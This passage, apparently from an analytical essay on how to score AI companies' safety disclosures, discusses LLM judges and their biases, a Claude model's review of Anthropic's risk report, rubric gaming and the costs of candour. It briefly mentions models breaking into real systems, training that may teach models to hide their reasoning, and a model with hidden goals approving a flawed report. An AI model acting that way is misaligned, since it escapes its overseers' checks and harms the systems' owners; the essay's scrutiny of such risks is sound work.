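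The program measures completeness, so a detailed false statement scores as well as a detailed true one. An "absent" label may mean only that the search missed a page. Voting can't correct that, because all three models are given the same search results. If each model is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is still right only 80% of the time. The paper describes 23 subsections but lists 36 in its scoring table, which would make the scores hard to reproduce.

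Judging whether evidence supports a claim is more demanding. In *Stateful Discovery*, Chen, Liu and Yang (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to do this for claims that AI systems had made about scientific datasets. They put every system's output into the same format, then gave the model each claim with its evidence and had it score the support from 1 to 5. To compare two sets of claims, they had the model judge them twice, in opposite orders, and recorded a tie if the verdicts conflicted.

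These precautions would suit system cards too, but they don't show that the judge is right. Experts would have to check a sample of the same claims to establish that. A judge given only the evidence a company supplies also can't find what the company left out.

Chen and colleagues scored a claim's value separately from its support, because a claim that merely restates the data is easy to support. On one group of tasks, a simple AI agent averaged 4.27 for support but only 2.51 for value. Scoring value separately would also show when a system card's high average comes from claims nobody disputes.

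Research on language models as judges has found other biases. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But it tended to favour longer answers, and its verdict could depend on which answer came first. The following year, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that models rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. Newer models may do better, but anyone using one to grade safety documents should still test it for these biases, especially if companies use similar models to draft them.

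Models can also add certainty that a source lacks. The OECD entry's summary, which is marked as AI-generated, gives safety concerns as the reason Anthropic won't release its internal Model 2. Mowshowitz, who reviewed the full report, treats danger as only one of several plausible reasons, along with the possibility that Anthropic had specialised the model for internal work.

### When a model grades its maker

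Anthropic included a review by Claude Mythos 5 in its August 2026 risk report. According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, then asked it to look for anything in the draft that was misleading, missing or needlessly redacted.

The model began by disclosing a conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models." It called the draft candid and largely faithful, but criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain material out of the training data had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into that data. It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about the models' alignment, when it could have safely published a less detailed account.

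Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said two of them would have been worth addressing in more detail, given more time. The model's output also revealed that the decision to raise the misalignment rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", a fact that someone scoring the rest of the text could not have known.

The objection about redaction has some indirect support. Mowshowitz places the missing incident in the part of the report about monitoring internal AI use. METR later concluded that examples withheld from the public version made this monitoring look weaker. METR and Claude may have meant different incidents, but both thought the public version left out something important.

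The review doesn't replace an independent one. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what the model missed, and testing it on documents with planted omissions would help to find out. The company chose the question and the records, and could have repeated the review until it liked the answer. If a model gives a favourable verdict half the time, there is about a 97% chance of getting at least one in five attempts. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, but a company can rule it out by committing in advance to publish every run. The reviewing model could also share the faults that the document is supposed to assess. For example, a model with hidden goals would have a reason to approve a report that failed to find them.

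Using a rival's model would avoid the most obvious conflict of interest, though companies may not want to share their private records with a competitor. Outside critics have the problem too. Mowshowitz credits Claude Opus with catching a mistake in his own reading of Anthropic's report, and Zhu used Claude for most of the coding in the silent-revision study. If a company and its critics rely on similar models, they may share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

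### How companies could write for the scorers

Companies already adjust their wording for machines. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023), Sean Cao and colleagues found that after Loughran and McDonald published their list of negative financial words in 2011, companies whose filings attracted more automated readers used fewer of those words.

AI companies could adapt faster, because the Atlas costs less than six cents per model to run. A company could test 100 drafts for under $6. Mamirov and colleagues want companies to respond to the scores, and offer a live dashboard that shows where each one is losing marks. A company with a low mark for child safety could run the missing tests, which would benefit everyone, but its score may rise just as much if it only writes a more detailed paragraph about child safety.

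The candour rubric has similar weaknesses. A company could earn marks for caveats by listing several harmless ones next to a claim. It could also earn a 2 for stated confidence by writing, "We would abandon this conclusion if the model designed and released a pandemic virus without human help." Such a result would disprove the claim, but the danger would be obvious by then without a system card. Readers should therefore ask whether a disproving result could plausibly turn up in a test before release.

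A company can also change the standard instead of its wording. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August, Anthropic wrote that its models may significantly help relevant attackers but don't meet the new threshold. A rubric that scores only whether a model stayed below the threshold would not capture the importance of that change. Mowshowitz considers substitution for experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other ways a model could help.

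Scorers can make gaming harder by publishing their general principles but waiting until a document comes out to choose which claims to examine. They can also have people recheck a random sample of machine scores and every score that has risen sharply since the last version. Keeping the whole rubric secret would make gaming harder still, but then companies couldn't challenge unfair questions and other researchers couldn't test the rubric.

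### The penalty on candour

Companies that disclose more give critics more to criticize. When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August because it had become less certain, Axios reported that the company saw AI risks rising. A company that wanted to avoid such coverage could have kept the old rating.

Rep. Greg Casar also criticized Anthropic after it disclosed that its models had broken into real systems. In a follow-up letter published by his office, he called the disclosures "troubling on [their] own terms". He noted that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. These criticisms are reasonable, but he could make them only because Anthropic had supplied the details.

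Suppose a company loses 10 units of business and reputation if it discloses a failure, and 40 if it stays silent and someone else exposes it. The company does better to disclose if the chance of exposure is above 25%. If harsher criticism raises the loss from disclosure to 20, that chance has to be above 50%. Criticism of candid companies can therefore lead companies to disclose less, even when every criticism is correct.

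When a company stays silent about its failures, it also makes it harder for other companies to find theirs. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted the search in which Anthropic found its own break-ins. Anthropic says it publishes its failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps.

Some people who favour outside scrutiny of system cards recognise this danger. They expect the cards to get worse as models become more dangerous, because companies will have more to lose from alarming results and more secrets to protect. They want outsiders to look for invalid arguments, unrealistic premises and alternative explanations. But they think publishing a poor card should never attract more hostility than publishing none. They propose pairing each criticism of a company's disclosure with a demand that its rivals answer the same question.

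For example, Anthropic disclosed that its training process had sometimes accidentally exposed a model's chain of thought to grading, which can teach the model to hide its reasoning. The company estimated that this affected 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. Critics can object to those figures and also ask OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI for their own.

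This is a good partial answer. In the numerical example, if pressure lowers each silent company's payoff by 8, disclosure becomes worthwhile once the chance of exposure is above 30%, instead of 50%. A specific question also leaves fewer innocent explanations for silence, because a company that hasn't measured the problem can say so, and one that has measured it and found nothing has a reason to publish the result.

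But the method depends on some company disclosing the problem first, and it has little effect on a company that doesn't care what its critics think. Journalists may also report the criticism but leave out the question to rivals. In August, The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its safeguard failures. A legal duty to answer would be more effective, because it would apply to companies that ignore criticism too.

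Critics can reduce the penalty by judging a company's candour separately from its conduct. The August report left Mowshowitz slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected stronger arguments. But he was "a big fan" of the report and praised Anthropic for revealing embarrassing failures that it didn't have to disclose. A scorer can do the same by never lowering a company's candour score because a fact it disclosed is alarming.

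### Bias among critics

Critics have beliefs and interests too. Mowshowitz thinks that automating AI research would probably end in disaster by default, so he may find reassuring arguments weaker than another reader would. That doesn't make his objections wrong, and he initially doubted that Anthropic's risk reports would be worthwhile but later changed his mind. Readers learn less from a critic who has never accepted a reassuring claim from any company, because they can predict the verdict before the document comes out.

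Financial interests can bias scores in either direction. A company's rivals gain if its safety claims look weak, while its investors gain if those claims look strong. Campaign groups may attract more donations, and newsletters more subscribers, when the danger seems greater. Evaluators like METR also depend on companies for access.

Cooperation between a reviewer and a company can also make it harder to separate their contributions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR and Anthropic exchanged drafts, and both revised their documents. This helps remove factual errors, but readers of the final versions can't easily tell what either side originally thought. METR handled this better in May 2026, when it published its original and updated reviews together, with an appendix explaining the differences (METR, 2026).

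Critics can disclose their interests, as they expect companies to. Staufer and colleagues ask auditors to describe their incentives, access and resources, and people who publish scores could do the same. Their disclosure should include who funds them, whether they own shares in an AI company, and which AI models they used.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* proposes extending Community Notes, the system that adds context to posts on X, to the whole internet. Short notes would appear beside questionable claims, but only if a large consensus of readers would find them helpful. This could block notes that appeal only to a company's supporters or opponents. It could also block a correct technical objection that few people understand, so the system would work better for correcting plain factual errors than for settling disputes about evidence.

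Having readers with opposing views score the same claims would help with those disputes. Readers who all expect AI to be catastrophic may reach a kappa of 0.8 because they share that expectation, and so may readers who all think the danger is exaggerated. If a reader from each group independently finds the same missing caveat, a shared expectation about the danger can't explain their agreement.
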